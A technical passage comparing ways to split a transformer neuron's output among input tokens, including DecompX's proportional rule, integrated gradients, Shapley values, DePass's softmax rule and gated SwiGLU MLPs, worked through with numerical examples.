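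The paper contrasts this with DecompX, which it describes as using a "coarse linear approximation", whereas its own split involves no approximation. It leaves the effect of that difference to future work. But the integral has a simple solution. Every partial derivative of $\tilde g$ is $g'$ evaluated at the total, and at point $t$ of the path the total is $tS$. For nonzero $S$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_k=a_k\int_0^1g'(tS)\,dt=a_k\,\frac{g(S)-g(0)}{S}=a_k\,\frac{g(S)}{S}.$$

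This is the DecompX rule. The slope of the line from the origin to $(S,\,g(S))$ is the average slope of the curve between those two points, which integrated gradients computes. Given the same pre-activation and token parts, DecompX and integrated gradients therefore divide a neuron's output identically. This holds even if $g$ is not monotonic, and the corner of ReLU at zero doesn't affect the integral.

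The underlying identity is not new. Ancona and colleagues pointed out that for ReLU and tanh, $g(S)/S$ is the average gradient between 0 and $S$. A closely related formula appears in DeepLIFT, an attribution method introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). Its Rescale rule compares the actual pre-activation $S$ with a reference value $S_0$ and uses the slope

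$$\frac{g(S)-g(S_0)}{S-S_0}.$$

This is the average slope of $g$ between $S_0$ and $S$, so at a single neuron the Rescale rule gives the same result as integrated gradients from a baseline whose total is $S_0$. Setting $S_0=0$ gives the case above.

The closed form also takes less computation, since it needs only one division per neuron. Kobayashi and colleagues evaluate the integral numerically, and they warn that their analysis would be computationally demanding for models with billions of parameters. The closed form avoids the small error of numerical integration, so in practice the supposedly approximate formula is more accurate than their numerical method. Keeping a separate vector for every token still takes a lot of computing resources.

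### Where the two methods differ

In a model with biases, $S$ includes the bias $b$ that reaches the neuron, and both methods compute the slope $\theta = g(S)/S$ from this total. Kobayashi and colleagues treat $b$ as one more input alongside the tokens, with its own contribution $\theta b$. DecompX first divides $b$ among the tokens by the AbsDot rule, then multiplies each token's part, including its share of $b$, by $\theta$.

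Suppose two tokens supply 4 and 1 to a ReLU neuron with a bias of $-3$, so the pre-activation and the output are both 2. If the bias is kept separate, the tokens get 4 and 1 and the bias gets $-3$. AbsDot computes each token's share of the bias from whole vectors, so the shares can't be worked out from one neuron, but if each were one half, the tokens would get 2.5 and $-0.5$. Another option is to use the neuron with no tokens present as the reference, as DeepLIFT would with an all-zero input. The pre-activation then moves from $-3$ to 2, and the slope is $(2-0)/5=0.4$.

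| Treatment of the bias | Token 1 | Token 2 | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input | 4 | 1 | $-3$ | 2 |
| Divided equally among tokens | 2.5 | $-0.5$ | none | 2 |
| Used as the starting point | 1.6 | 0.4 | none | 2 |

The DeepLIFT paper uses a similar neuron to argue for the last option. Its neuron fires only when its input exceeds 10, so an input of $10+\epsilon$ gives an output of $\epsilon$. Gradient × Input assigns $10+\epsilon$ to the input and $-10$ to the bias, while DeepLIFT assigns $\epsilon$ to the input. For ReLU neurons, the proportional rule with a separate bias gives the same answer as Gradient × Input, because the gate equals the derivative. A token's score can therefore jump from 0 to 10 as the neuron begins to fire. Reading these scores without the bias term would make a barely active neuron look strongly active.

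The bias also matters if integrated gradients is applied to the whole MLP instead of to each activation. Without $b_1$, the two give the same answer, because moving $z$ in a straight line from zero moves every pre-activation in a straight line from zero too. With $b_1$, the pre-activations start at the bias instead, which gives the result in the last row of the table. *LIG* (2026) integrates over a larger block, from the outputs of the attention heads to the output of the layer, and divides the credit among heads. Its scores may differ from those of a split made at each neuron.

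The other difference is that Kobayashi and colleagues analyze one layer at a time, whereas DecompX continues through every layer to the classifier's logits. Repeatedly applying integrated gradients to single neurons in this way is not the same as applying it to the whole network, because a straight path at the input generally becomes curved after the first nonlinear step and, as Ancona and colleagues note, average gradients don't obey the chain rule.

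In their experiments, DeepLIFT still approximated integrated gradients well most of the time, especially in simple models. It failed in recurrent networks whose units multiply signals. Transformers also multiply signals, as when attention weights scale vectors, so DeepLIFT may not approximate integrated gradients well in them. DecompX holds the attention weights fixed, which avoids the completeness problem DeepLIFT had in those recurrent networks, but it can't have the theoretical guarantees of integrated gradients for the model as a whole.

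### The argument for proportional shares

Completeness alone doesn't determine how to split a neuron's output, but completeness and proportionality together allow only this rule. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists proportionality as a property that requires each input's attribution to be proportional to its value when the function depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero. A neuron meets both conditions, so token $k$ receives $c\,a_k$ for some constant $c$. Completeness requires $cS=g(S)$, so $c=g(S)/S$.

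The idea comes from economics. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of investors whose joint return depends only on the total invested. Every dollar contributes equally, so each investor's payout should be proportional to the amount they put in. They prove that among attribution methods with a baseline, only integrated gradients satisfies proportionality together with four other conditions, including completeness. But they concede that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining machine learning models.

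The analogy fits a neuron better than they allow in one respect, since the activation function depends only on the total. But it fails for negative contributions. Sundararajan and Najmi define a cost-sharing problem as one with non-negative inputs and a function that never decreases, so no investor can withdraw money from the common fund, whereas a token can reduce a neuron's total input. If a ReLU neuron receives 10 and $-9.9$, its output is 0.1 and the rule credits the tokens with 10 and $-9.9$. If it receives 9.9 and $-10$, both tokens get zero. The inputs and output have hardly changed, but the contributions have gone from very large to nothing. GELU smooths this jump, giving about $(5.4,\,-5.3)$ in the first case and $(4.6,\,-4.6)$ in the second.

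### When tokens pull in opposite directions

Shapley values offer a useful comparison because they also satisfy completeness but judge a token by what happens when it joins the others. A token's Shapley value is its average marginal effect over all orders in which the tokens could arrive. With two tokens there are two orders, and the value for token 1 is

$$\tfrac12\big[g(a_1)-g(0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[g(a_1+a_2)-g(a_2)\big].$$

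For the ReLU neuron that receives 3 and $-2$, this gives 2 and $-1$, another of the divisions considered earlier.

A GELU neuron that receives 3 from token 1 and $-1$ from token 2 has a pre-activation of 2, a gate of $\Phi(2)\approx0.977$, and an output of about 1.95. The proportional rule assigns $3\times0.977\approx2.93$ to token 1 and $-1\times0.977\approx-0.98$ to token 2. For the Shapley values, we also need the output with each token alone, which is 2.996 for token 1 and $-0.159$ for token 2. Token 1 then gets $\tfrac12(2.996+1.954+0.159)\approx2.55$, and token 2 gets the remaining $-0.60$.

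In a second case the neuron receives 1 and $-3$. The gate is now $\Phi(-2)\approx0.023$, and the output is close to zero. The table also lists how much each token changes the output when the other is already present. These changes need not add up to the output.

| Inputs | Output | Proportional rule | Shapley values | Effect of adding each token last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,\,-1)$ | 1.95 | $(2.93,\,-0.98)$ | $(2.55,\,-0.60)$ | $(2.11,\,-1.04)$ |
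| $(1,\,-3)$ | $-0.05$ | $(0.02,\,-0.07)$ | $(0.40,\,-0.45)$ | $(-0.04,\,-0.89)$ |

In the first case, the methods agree on the signs and order of the tokens' contributions and differ moderately in their sizes. The disagreement is more serious in the second case, where token 2 switched the neuron off. Without token 2 the output would have been 0.84, but the proportional rule gives it only $-0.07$. Similarly, if a neuron responds to praise, and "good" supplies 1 while "not" supplies $-3$, the rule would assign only a small contribution to each word. Those contributions accurately describe what the neuron passed on, but they are misleading about why it passed on so little.

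Sundararajan and Najmi explain the gap by connecting the two methods. If we cut each input into many small equal pieces and compute Shapley values for the pieces, the totals approach integrated gradients as the pieces get smaller, provided the function is smooth. The proportional rule therefore corresponds to tokens arriving together, a little of each at a time. In the second case, every small piece of "good" arrives with three times as much of "not", so the running total goes straight from 0 to $-2$ and never reaches the positive values that would activate the neuron. Shapley values for whole tokens include the order in which "good" arrives first and activates the neuron.

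Shapley values aren't necessarily better. For the cube of a sum with inputs 5 and 1, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, in the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the integrated gradients result somewhat more principled. Shapley values at a neuron remove a token's part of one pre-activation but leave everything earlier in the network unchanged, so they don't give the effect of deleting the word from the text either.

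Still, the weakness with opposing inputs is well known. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) notes that DeepLIFT gained a second rule, RevealCancel, to handle failures shared by the Rescale rule and integrated gradients. RevealCancel considers positive and negative contributions separately. Modarressi and colleagues mention that a different slope for each token might capture an activation function's behavior more accurately. They chose a common slope because it is efficient and guarantees completeness, and because more complex rules would need more justification.

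### A small comparison on BERT-tiny

Kobayashi and colleagues checked whether the choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values affected their results. They used BERT-tiny, a two-layer version of BERT, and calculated Shapley values in three ways, one exact and two based on sampling. Exact values require the neuron's output for every subset of tokens, so each additional token doubles the number of outputs to compute. With 15 tokens, there are 32,768 subsets for each neuron.

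They timed the methods on inputs of 5, 10 and 15 tokens. At 15 tokens, each Shapley method took more than 15 minutes, while integrated gradients took less than a second. They also applied all the methods to 10 inputs of at most 15 tokens from a collection of movie reviews. For each method, they measured how much the MLP, the residual connection and the normalization each changed the contribution map, using one minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after the step. The changes were similar across methods, so they concluded that the choice of method was unlikely to affect their findings significantly.

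Ten short inputs to a two-layer model are thin evidence about longer texts or larger models, where more tokens contribute to each neuron. The measure is also indirect, because it compares how much each method's map changed instead of comparing the maps themselves. Two methods could reorder different tokens and still produce the same amount of change. Each entry in a contribution map also combines hundreds of neurons, so large disagreements at individual neurons, like the one over "not good", could average out in the map.

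## Other ways to divide a neuron's output, and gated MLPs

The proportional rule is one of many splits that satisfy completeness. Some methods average over the orders in which tokens can be added, and DePass turns the tokens' inputs into shares that are always positive. Gated MLPs allow even more splits, because each neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the tokens.

### Contextual decomposition

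Murdoch and colleagues (2018) introduced an early alternative, contextual decomposition, in *Beyond Word Importance*. They developed it for LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and use gates to control what they store. The method scores phrases and interactions between words as well as single words, so an analyst can measure what "not good" contributes as a unit. On two sentiment datasets, Murdoch and colleagues found that its word scores compared favorably with those of earlier methods and that it could also pick out phrases of differing sentiment.

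The method splits each hidden vector into a part for the chosen words and a remainder for everything else. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) describes the split as a set of Shapley decompositions, one for each gating mechanism. Take a function with $g(0)=0$ that receives $r$ from the chosen words and $q$ from the rest. Averaging over the two orders of addition gives the chosen words

$$\tfrac12\,g(r)+\tfrac12\big[g(r+q)-g(q)\big],$$

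and the remainder gets whatever is left of $g(r+q)$. Nothing in this formula is specific to LSTMs, so it works equally well for a neuron in a transformer's MLP. It needs only three values of the activation function, however long the text is, whereas exact Shapley values for every token need the output for every subset.

Because of this saving, the tokens' scores may not add up to the neuron's output. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 2, 2 and $-3$ from three tokens, so that its output is 1. Comparing each token in turn with the other two gives scores of 1.5, 1.5 and $-1.5$, which total 1.5. Within each comparison, the token's score and the score for the other two together add up to 1, but the three tokens' scores come from three different comparisons. Shapley values computed for all three tokens together are about 1.33, 1.33 and $-1.67$, which add up to 1.

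LSTMs also multiply gates by signals. If the gate splits into $G_r+G_q$ and the signal into $s_r+s_q$, their product has four terms:

$$G_rs_r+G_rs_q+G_qs_r+G_qs_q.$$

Contextual decomposition credits the chosen words with $G_rs_r$ and puts the other three terms, including the two interactions, in the remainder. A word that acts mainly by changing the effect of other words therefore gets little credit. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* lists this allocation of interactions as one source of error in the method. The paper also uses another error, the departures from a linear split, to measure how strongly parts of a sentence depend on each other.

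### The softmax rule in DePass

In DePass, Hong and colleagues use the softmax function to share out a neuron's output. If token $k$ supplies $a_k$ to the pre-activation and the neuron's actual output is $h$, the token receives

$$\alpha_k h,\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_l e^{a_l}}.$$

The shares $\alpha_k$ sum to one, so the contributions add up to $h$.

Suppose three tokens supply 3, $-1$ and 0. The exponentials are 20.09, 0.37 and 1, which gives shares of about 0.94, 0.02 and 0.05. For a ReLU neuron the output is 2, and the rules divide it as follows:

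| Rule | Token supplying 3 | Token supplying $-1$ | Token supplying 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3 | $-1$ | 0 |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | $-0.5$ | 0 |
| Shifted linear | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Softmax | 1.87 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

As an alternative to softmax, Hong and colleagues tried the shifted linear rule, which subtracts the smallest input from every input and then divides by the sum. They also tried a linear decomposition of the activation, which appears to be the proportional rule. They acknowledge that softmax is a heuristic and chose it because it did best in masking tests.

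Softmax does avoid the very large credits that the proportional rule gives when inputs nearly cancel. For the ReLU neuron that receives 10 and $-9.9$, softmax gives almost all of the 0.1 output to the first token and almost nothing to the second. No token can receive more than the neuron produced, and the contributions shrink smoothly to zero as the neuron's output does.

But softmax achieves this by assigning almost none of the output to the opposing token. In the earlier example of a neuron that responds to praise, softmax assigns 98% of the output to "good" and 2% to "not", the word that switched the neuron off.

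More generally, softmax shares are always positive, so every token gets a contribution of the same sign from a given neuron. The method therefore can't show that one token raised a neuron's activation while another lowered it. A token's total score can still be negative, because some neurons lower the logit. For example, DePass gives the start-of-text token a score of $-0.30$ for the answer "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

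### Credit for supplying nothing

Softmax gives a share even to a token that supplies nothing, since $e^0=1$, and these shares add up in longer texts. Suppose one token supplies 3 and 20 others supply nothing. The proportional rule gives the first token the whole output, while softmax gives it $20.09/40.09$, or about half, and divides the rest among 20 tokens that did not affect the neuron. With 100 such tokens, the first token's share falls to 17%.

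The shares also depend on the scale of the inputs. Inputs of 3, $-1$ and 0 give the first token 94%, but if all three are ten times smaller, its share falls to 41%. The proportional rule gives the same shares in both cases. The neuron receives the normalized vector, but the printed DePass formula for the shares uses the contributions before normalization. Because scale matters, implementing that formula literally would give different shares than using the normalized contributions. The omission is probably shorthand, since the printed formula for attention also leaves out the normalization.

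In a left-to-right model, later tokens can't affect an earlier position, so their contribution vectors there should be zero. But the softmax formula as printed sums over all tokens in the text, so it would assign later tokens part of a vector that the model computed without them.

One of the DePass case studies suggests that the implementation excludes later tokens from the softmax. Hong and colleagues divide a climate-change feature's activation at the word "climate" in a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. They list six source tokens, all at or before that position, whose contributions total 36.3, while the activation is 35.25. Three of the sources, "the", "relationship" and "between", each contribute 1.4844. Softmax would give identical values to tokens that supply almost nothing. If the 26 tokens after "climate" had each received the same value, they would have added more than 38 to the total. Together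 they could have added so little only if the code left them out of the softmax or their contributions happened to cancel.

### Merging tokens

An attribution method also has to deal with words that the model splits into several tokens. Under the proportional rule the word's contribution is the sum of its tokens' contributions, since $\theta a_1+\theta a_2=\theta(a_1+a_2)$. This stays true through the whole network as long as the other steps are linear too. (AbsDot, the DecompX rule for sharing biases, can break it, because the absolute value of a sum is not always the sum of the absolute values.)

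Softmax is not additive in this way, because $e^{a_1+a_2}$ generally differs from $e^{a_1}+e^{a_2}$. If two tokens each supply the same amount $a$, merging them raises their total share when $a$ exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ and lowers it when $a$ is smaller. Even tokens that supply nothing each get a small share, so merging two of them leaves one small share instead of two.

Hong and colleagues show the effect with the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of". Scored separately, "Catal" gets 6.16 and "onia" 1.27, a total of 7.43. When DePass treats "Catalonia" as one component from the start, the word gets 6.38. The scores for the whole prompt add up to about 26.2 either way, so the other words' scores rise by a combined 1.05. For example, the score for "to" rises from 1.16 to 1.37, although the word and the model's computation are unchanged.

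In a second prompt, about the actress Danielle Darrieux, merging each name's tokens raises the first name's score from 1.30 to 1.85 and lowers the surname's from 6.05 to 4.12. Hong and colleagues regard both token and word scores as effective, and suggest that a high score on one fragment may show what triggered the model's memory of the full word. Still, the size of these changes is a reason for caution when comparing words that the model splits into different numbers of tokens.

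### Two branches in one neuron

All of these rules assume that a neuron receives a single number. In many newer models it receives two. According to Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, most competitive language models now use SwiGLU, a gated MLP that computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z)=\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(zW_G)\odot zW_U\big)W_D.$$

$W_G$ produces the gate input of each neuron and $W_U$ its content input. If token $k$ supplies $a_k$ to the gate and $b_k$ to the content, the neuron's output is

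$$\mathrm{SiLU}(A)\,B,\qquad A=\sum_k a_k,\quad B=\sum_k b_k.$$

The proportional rule replaces $\mathrm{SiLU}(A)$ by $\theta A$, with the slope $\theta=1/(1+e^{-A})$ held fixed, which leaves a product of two sums:

$$\theta AB=\sum_k\sum_l\theta a_kb_l.$$

Each term belongs to a pair of tokens, one acting through the gate and the other through the content. Scoring each token requires a further rule for dividing each term between the pair.

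Suppose two tokens supply $a=(2,-1)$ to the gate and $b=(1,1)$ to the content. Then $A=1$, $B=2$ and $\theta\approx0.73$, so the output is about 1.46. The pairs contribute:

| | Content from token 1 | Content from token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate from token 1** | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| **Gate from token 2** | $-0.73$ | $-0.73$ |

Arras and colleagues describe two rules for products in layer-wise relevance propagation. One holds the gate fixed and gives all the credit to the content, so each token gets the sum of its column, which is 0.73 for both. The other gives half the credit to each branch, so a token gets half of its row plus half of its column. Token 1 then gets $(2.92+0.73)/2\approx1.83$ and token 2 gets $(-1.46+0.73)/2\approx-0.37$. Both rules are complete, but token 2 raises the output under the first and lowers it under the second.

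Removing token 2 from this neuron raises the output from 1.46 to 1.76, because the gate opens further and this outweighs the lost content. Giving half the credit to each branch correctly makes token 2's contribution negative. Shapley values agree, at 1.75 for token 1 and $-0.28$ for token 2. Holding the gate fixed leaves out token 2's effect on the gate.

The case for holding the gate fixed is also weaker here than in attention. An attention weight never exceeds 1, but SiLU's output has no upper limit and almost equals its input for large positive inputs. Suppose token 1 supplies 5 to the gate and nothing to the content, while token 2 supplies 5 to the content and nothing to the gate. The output is 24.8, and neither token could have produced any of it alone. Holding the gate fixed assigns all of it to token 2. If the tokens swapped roles, the output would be the same but all the credit would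 go to token 1. Dividing the credit equally gives each token 12.4 in both cases.

However, equal division brings back a problem of the proportional rule, which is that tokens can get large opposing scores when the neuron's output is small. Suppose two tokens supply 10 and $-9.9$ to the gate, and only the first supplies content, with a value of 1. The output is 0.05. The tokens get 0.05 and 0 if the gate is held fixed, but 2.65 and $-2.60$ under equal division. The large scores reflect a real opposition, since the output would be about 10 without the second token, but they can dominate a decomposition even though the neuron contributed almost nothing.

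### What integrated gradients would need

Kobayashi and colleagues state that their split covers every activation function then used in transformers, and they list SwiGLU among them. But their formula applies the activation function to a single sum of the tokens' contributions for each neuron, while a SwiGLU neuron needs two sums. They analyzed only models with ungated MLPs, from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and OPT families, and left Mistral and Mixtral to future work.

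The method does extend to this case. Both inputs of every token have to move together from zero to their actual values. At point $t$ of the path the totals are $tA$ and $tB$, so token $k$ receives

$$a_kB\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{SiLU}'(tA)\,dt+b_k\int_0^1\mathrm{SiLU}(tA)\,dt.$$

Let $J$ stand for the second integral. Integration by parts shows that the first equals $(\mathrm{SiLU}(A)-J)/A$, so for nonzero $A$ the token's contribution is

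$$\frac{a_k}{A}\,B\,\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(A)-J\big)+b_kJ.$$

The contributions add up to $\mathrm{SiLU}(A)\,B$, as completeness requires. But the slope $g(S)/S$ no longer gives the individual contributions, because the method also has to divide the output between the branches, and $J$ determines that division.

If the activation were ReLU, an open gate would give $J=A/2$ and each branch would get half the output. The equal division therefore matches integrated gradients for a plain product. With SiLU, the split differs from half by an amount that depends on $A$. In the example with $A=1$, $J$ is about 0.33, the content branch gets 45% of the output, and the tokens receive 1.94 and $-0.47$. At $A=-5$, where the gate is almost closed, the content branch gets 4.7 times the output and the gate branch gets $-3.7$ times. These amounts nearly cancel, but dividing them among different tokens can produce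 contributions much larger than the neuron's output.

The argument that selects the proportional rule for an ungated neuron doesn't select a unique rule for a gated one, because proportionality constrains functions that depend only on the sum of their inputs, and a gated neuron depends on two separate sums. Integrated gradients is still one principled choice, but holding the gate fixed doesn't violate proportionality.

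### The rules that recent methods use

Layer-wise Target Propagation divides the credit between the branches. It starts from the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and carries this vector backward through the layers. A token's score is the dot product of its starting vector with the vector that arrives at its position. At a gated neuron, the method combines two routes:

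- The content route holds $\mathrm{SiLU}(A)$ fixed and gives token $k$ the amount $\mathrm{SiLU}(A)\,b_k$.
- The gate route holds $B$ fixed, replaces SiLU by its ratio of output to input, and gives token $k$ the amount $\theta a_kB$.

Each route alone would account for the whole output, so the method multiplies them by weights that sum to one. With the default weights of 0.5, the example gives 1.83 and $-0.37$. The derivation in the paper's appendix is the one to implement, because the gate formula in the main text omits the factor $B$. Without that factor, the two scores would be 1.10 and 0, which do not add up to the output of 1.46.

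The choice of weights can change the sign of a token's score. In the example, token 2's score is negative when the content route has less than two-thirds of the weight and positive when it has more. Jantsch and colleagues varied the balance between content and control in attention and MLPs together. Token attributions worked best when the content routes had 50% to 70% of the weight, a range in which token 2's score changes sign. Attributions to individual heads and neurons worked best at about 20%, so Jantsch and colleagues chose 50% as a compromise.

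Jantsch and colleagues use a similar division in attention, with half the weight on the vectors that attention moves and a quarter each on the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its scores. A word can therefore receive credit for influencing where attention goes. The MLP rule preserves completeness, but the approximation for the attention softmax loses about 2.3% of the score in each layer, and these losses accumulate. On 200 factual prompts, the average normalized gap between the token scores and the target logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for Gradient × Input. The method also leaves out some interactions between components, and they warn that it may become less faithful where components are strongly coupled.

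AttnLRP, a variant of relevance propagation from 2024, also gives half the credit to each factor of a product. Arras and colleagues show how to do this with ordinary gradient software. Gradient × Input gives each factor credit for the whole product, so the total comes out twice too large. Their implementation therefore replaces a product $uv$ by

$$\tfrac12uv+\big[\tfrac12uv\big]_{\text{constant}},$$

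where the software treats the bracket as a constant. The value stays the same but the gradient is halved. To hold the gate fixed instead, the software treats the gate alone as a constant. Arras and colleagues compared AttnLRP with the older fixed-gate version on Llama 3.2, among other models. But the two versions also treat attention weights differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule for gated MLPs.

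Backward methods like these depend on a rule that multiplies every token's part by the same coefficients. DePass's softmax shares depend nonlinearly on each token's own input, so it has to carry every component forward separately. Jantsch and colleagues point out that the computation DePass needs grows with the number of components, while the computation for their own method does not.

It is less clear how DePass handles gated MLPs. Hong and colleagues test it on Llama and Qwen models, which use SwiGLU, but their equations describe an ungated MLP with a single input matrix. A natural extension would use softmax to split the neuron's actual output, after the gate and content are multiplied. The equations don't specify whether the shares should come from the gate inputs, the content inputs or both. In the example, the gate inputs would give contributions of 1.39 and 0.07, while the content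 inputs would give 0.73 each.

| Rule for the example neuron | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate held fixed | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Half to each branch | 1.83 | $-0.37$ |
| Integrated gradients over both branches | 1.94 | $-0.47$ |
| Shapley values | 1.75 | $-0.28$ |
| Softmax over gate inputs | 1.39 | 0.07 |
| Softmax over content inputs | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Every row sums to the neuron's output of 1.46, apart from rounding, so you can't tell from completeness which rule a DePass implementation uses for gated neurons. Anyone trying to reproduce its scores on Llama or Qwen would need to check the code.

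## From the first layer to a class score or next-token score

Each rule so far handles one step of the network. Applying the rules in order to every contribution vector splits a logit into contributions from the input tokens. Modarressi and colleagues did this for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers in DecompX, which they describe as the first vector-based method to include the classification head.

### The DecompX procedure

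For a post-norm model such as BERT, the steps are:

1. Run the model normally and store the attention weights, the standard deviation at each normalization and every neuron's pre-activation.
2. Set $x_{i\leftarrow i}=x_i^0$ at every position and $x_{i\leftarrow k}=0$ for every other token $k$.
3. Pass the contributions through attention with the stored weights and add the residual connection: $u_{i\leftarrow k}=x_{i\leftarrow k}+\sum_h\sum_j\alpha^h_{ij}\,x_{j\leftarrow k}W^h$.
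4. Normalize each contribution with the stored standard deviation of the whole vector: $z_{i\leftarrow k}=\frac{u_{i\leftarrow k}-m(u_{i\leftarrow k})}{s(u_i)}\odot\gamma$.
5. Compute each token's part of the pre-activations, $p_{i\leftarrow k}=z_{i\leftarrow k}W_1$. Multiply it by the slopes $\theta_i=g(p_i)/p_i$, taken entry by entry, and then by $W_2$.
6. Add $z_{i\leftarrow k}$ to the result for the second residual connection, and normalize again as in step 4. This gives the contributions that enter the next layer.
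7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every layer.
8. Take the contributions at the position that the output head reads, and pass them through the head.

Wherever the model adds a bias, including $b_1$ in step 5, DecompX divides it among the tokens with AbsDot before going on.

After each step, the contributions to a position should add up to the vector the model computed there. Checking this sum shows which step introduced a coding error.

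### Why the procedure keeps whole vectors

Suppose the last layer's vector at the position read by the head is $(1,3)$, with $(2,1)$ from token 1 and $(-1,2)$ from token 2. Both contributions have length $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, so a contribution map based on length gives the tokens equal shares. Now let the logit of class A be the first entry and the logit of class B the second:

| | Length | Class A | Class B |
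|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2.24 | 2 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 2.24 | $-1$ | 2 |
| Sum | | 1 | 3 |

Token 1 supports class A and token 2 opposes it. The lengths contain neither the signs nor the difference between the classes.

Adding the head at the end of rollout wouldn't recover this information, because rollout has already discarded the directions in earlier layers. If the next layer's matrix doubles the first entry and deletes the second, the two contributions become $(4,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, which no longer have equal lengths. Rollout has only one number for each pair of positions, so it scales both contributions by the same factor. Modarressi and colleagues regard this loss as the most important weakness of the earlier vector-based methods.

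### BERT's classification head

A BERT classifier reads the final vector of [CLS], the special token at the start of the text. The vector first passes through the pooler, a layer with a tanh activation, and then through a linear classifier:

$$y=\tanh\big(x_{\mathrm{CLS}}W_{\mathrm{pool}}+b_{\mathrm{pool}}\big)\,W_{\mathrm{cls}}+b_{\mathrm{cls}}.$$

The proportional rule applies to tanh without difficulty, since tanh passes through the origin and never decreases. Its slope is $\tanh(S)/S$, which is close to 1 for small $S$ and falls toward zero as $S$ grows in either direction. Multiplying by $W_{\mathrm{cls}}$ then gives every token a number for each class $c$, and these numbers add up to the logit:

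$$y_c=\sum_k y_{c\leftarrow k}.$$

Suppose a pooler neuron receives 3 from token 1 and $-1$ from token 2. Its output is $\tanh(2)\approx0.96$ and the slope is about $0.96/2=0.48$, so the tokens get 1.45 and $-0.48$. If the classifier gives this neuron a weight of 1 for "positive" and $-1$ for "negative", token 1 adds 1.45 to the "positive" logit and subtracts 1.45 from the "negative" logit. Ordinary Gradient × Input would use the derivative of tanh, which is only 0.07 here because the neuron is almost at its maximum. It would give the tokens 0.21 and $-0.07$ for "positive", which understates both contributions.

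The proportional rule has the opposite problem with such neurons. Removing token 2 would raise the neuron's output only from 0.96 to 0.995, yet the rule assigns token 2 a contribution of $-0.48$.

### What a signed score means

A positive $y_{c\leftarrow k}$ means that token $k$'s part of the final vector raises the logit of class $c$. The model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token that adds 2 to every logit has no effect on them, despite its large positive scores. To see why the model chose class $c$ over class $c'$, an analyst can compute $y_{c\leftarrow k}-y_{c'\leftarrow k}$ for each token. Summed over tokens, these values equal the difference between the two logits. In the table above, token 1 contributes $-1$ to the lead of class B over class A and token 2 contributes 3. Arras and colleagues explain this kind of difference in their study of how models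 choose between singular and plural verbs.

Separate scores for each class can also correct a misleading explanation. In one natural-language-inference example labeled "entailment", Modarressi and colleagues found that GlobEnc and ALTI highlighted the words "or bolted". The DecompX scores showed that these words mattered for "contradiction" but mattered little for the predicted label. GlobEnc and ALTI stop at the encoder, so they would give the same explanation with a different classification head. DecompX itself also performed worse in masking tests when the head was left out.

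### Question answering and next-token prediction

For question answering, BERT has two output heads, which score each position as the possible start and end of the answer. DecompX multiplies the contribution vectors at the chosen start position by the start head's weights, and those at the chosen end position by the end head's weights, so each answer has two sets of token scores. The model selects the start position by comparing its start score with those of other positions, so a word that raises the start score equally at every position does not affect the choice. As with classes, subtracting the token scores at a competing position removes this common part.

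A language model needs only the contributions at the last position. If $w_y$ is the column of the output matrix for the next token $y$, token $k$ contributes

$$y_{y\leftarrow k}=\Big(\frac{x_{n\leftarrow k}}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_n)}\odot\gamma\Big)w_y$$

in a model with RMSNorm. Hong and colleagues print the formula without this final normalization, although their description of the model includes it. The scores add up to the model's actual logit only if the normalization is there.

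For the prompt "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital of", DePass gives "capital" a score of 5.27 and "Berlin" 3.48 for the answer "Germany". "Capital" may well raise the logits of other countries by a similar amount, in which case "Berlin" would contribute more to the difference between the logit for "Germany" and theirs. A score for the "Germany" logit alone can't show whether this happens. It also leaves out any effect a token has by lowering the logits of competing answers, a limitation that Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. They score logits rather than probabilities partly because gradients through the final softmax vanish when the model assigns one answer a probability close to 1.

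Some methods decompose the logit without dividing the MLP outputs among the input tokens. ALTI-Logit, a 2023 successor to ALTI that Arras and colleagues analyze, divides the attention outputs among the input tokens but leaves the output of each MLP at the last position as a separate term. The terms still add up to the logit, but the method doesn't attribute what those MLPs add at that position to any input token.

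### A decomposition for language models

Oh and Schuler published their decomposition of GPT-style models in the same year as DecompX. Apart from its separate bias-like term, it differs from DecompX in how it treats the MLP. At each neuron, Oh and Schuler replace the activation function by its tangent at the actual pre-activation $S$:

$$g(S)=g'(S)\,S+c,\qquad c=g(S)-g'(S)\,S.$$

Token $k$ gets $g'(S)\,a_k$, and the intercept $c$ is added to the bias-like term. With ReLU, the intercept is zero and the result matches that of the proportional rule with a separate bias. This applies to their experiments because the 125-million-parameter OPT model they used has ReLU MLPs.

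With GELU the rules differ, because the tangent rule gives the tokens the same parts as Gradient × Input. For the earlier neuron that receives 1 and $-3$, those parts add up to 0.22 more than the output, and the bias-like term makes up the difference. This term is the tangent's intercept, $-S^2\varphi(S)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Its size is at most about 0.29, so the rules assign nearly the same parts when a neuron is strongly active, but can assign parts with opposite signs when it is almost off.

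Oh and Schuler call the decomposition exact for any activation function that is differentiable almost everywhere, but exactness is not a reason to prefer the tangent. Any line through the point $(S,\,g(S))$ would give an exact total, provided its intercept goes into the bias-like term. For example, a horizontal line would assign the neuron's whole output to that term and nothing to the tokens.

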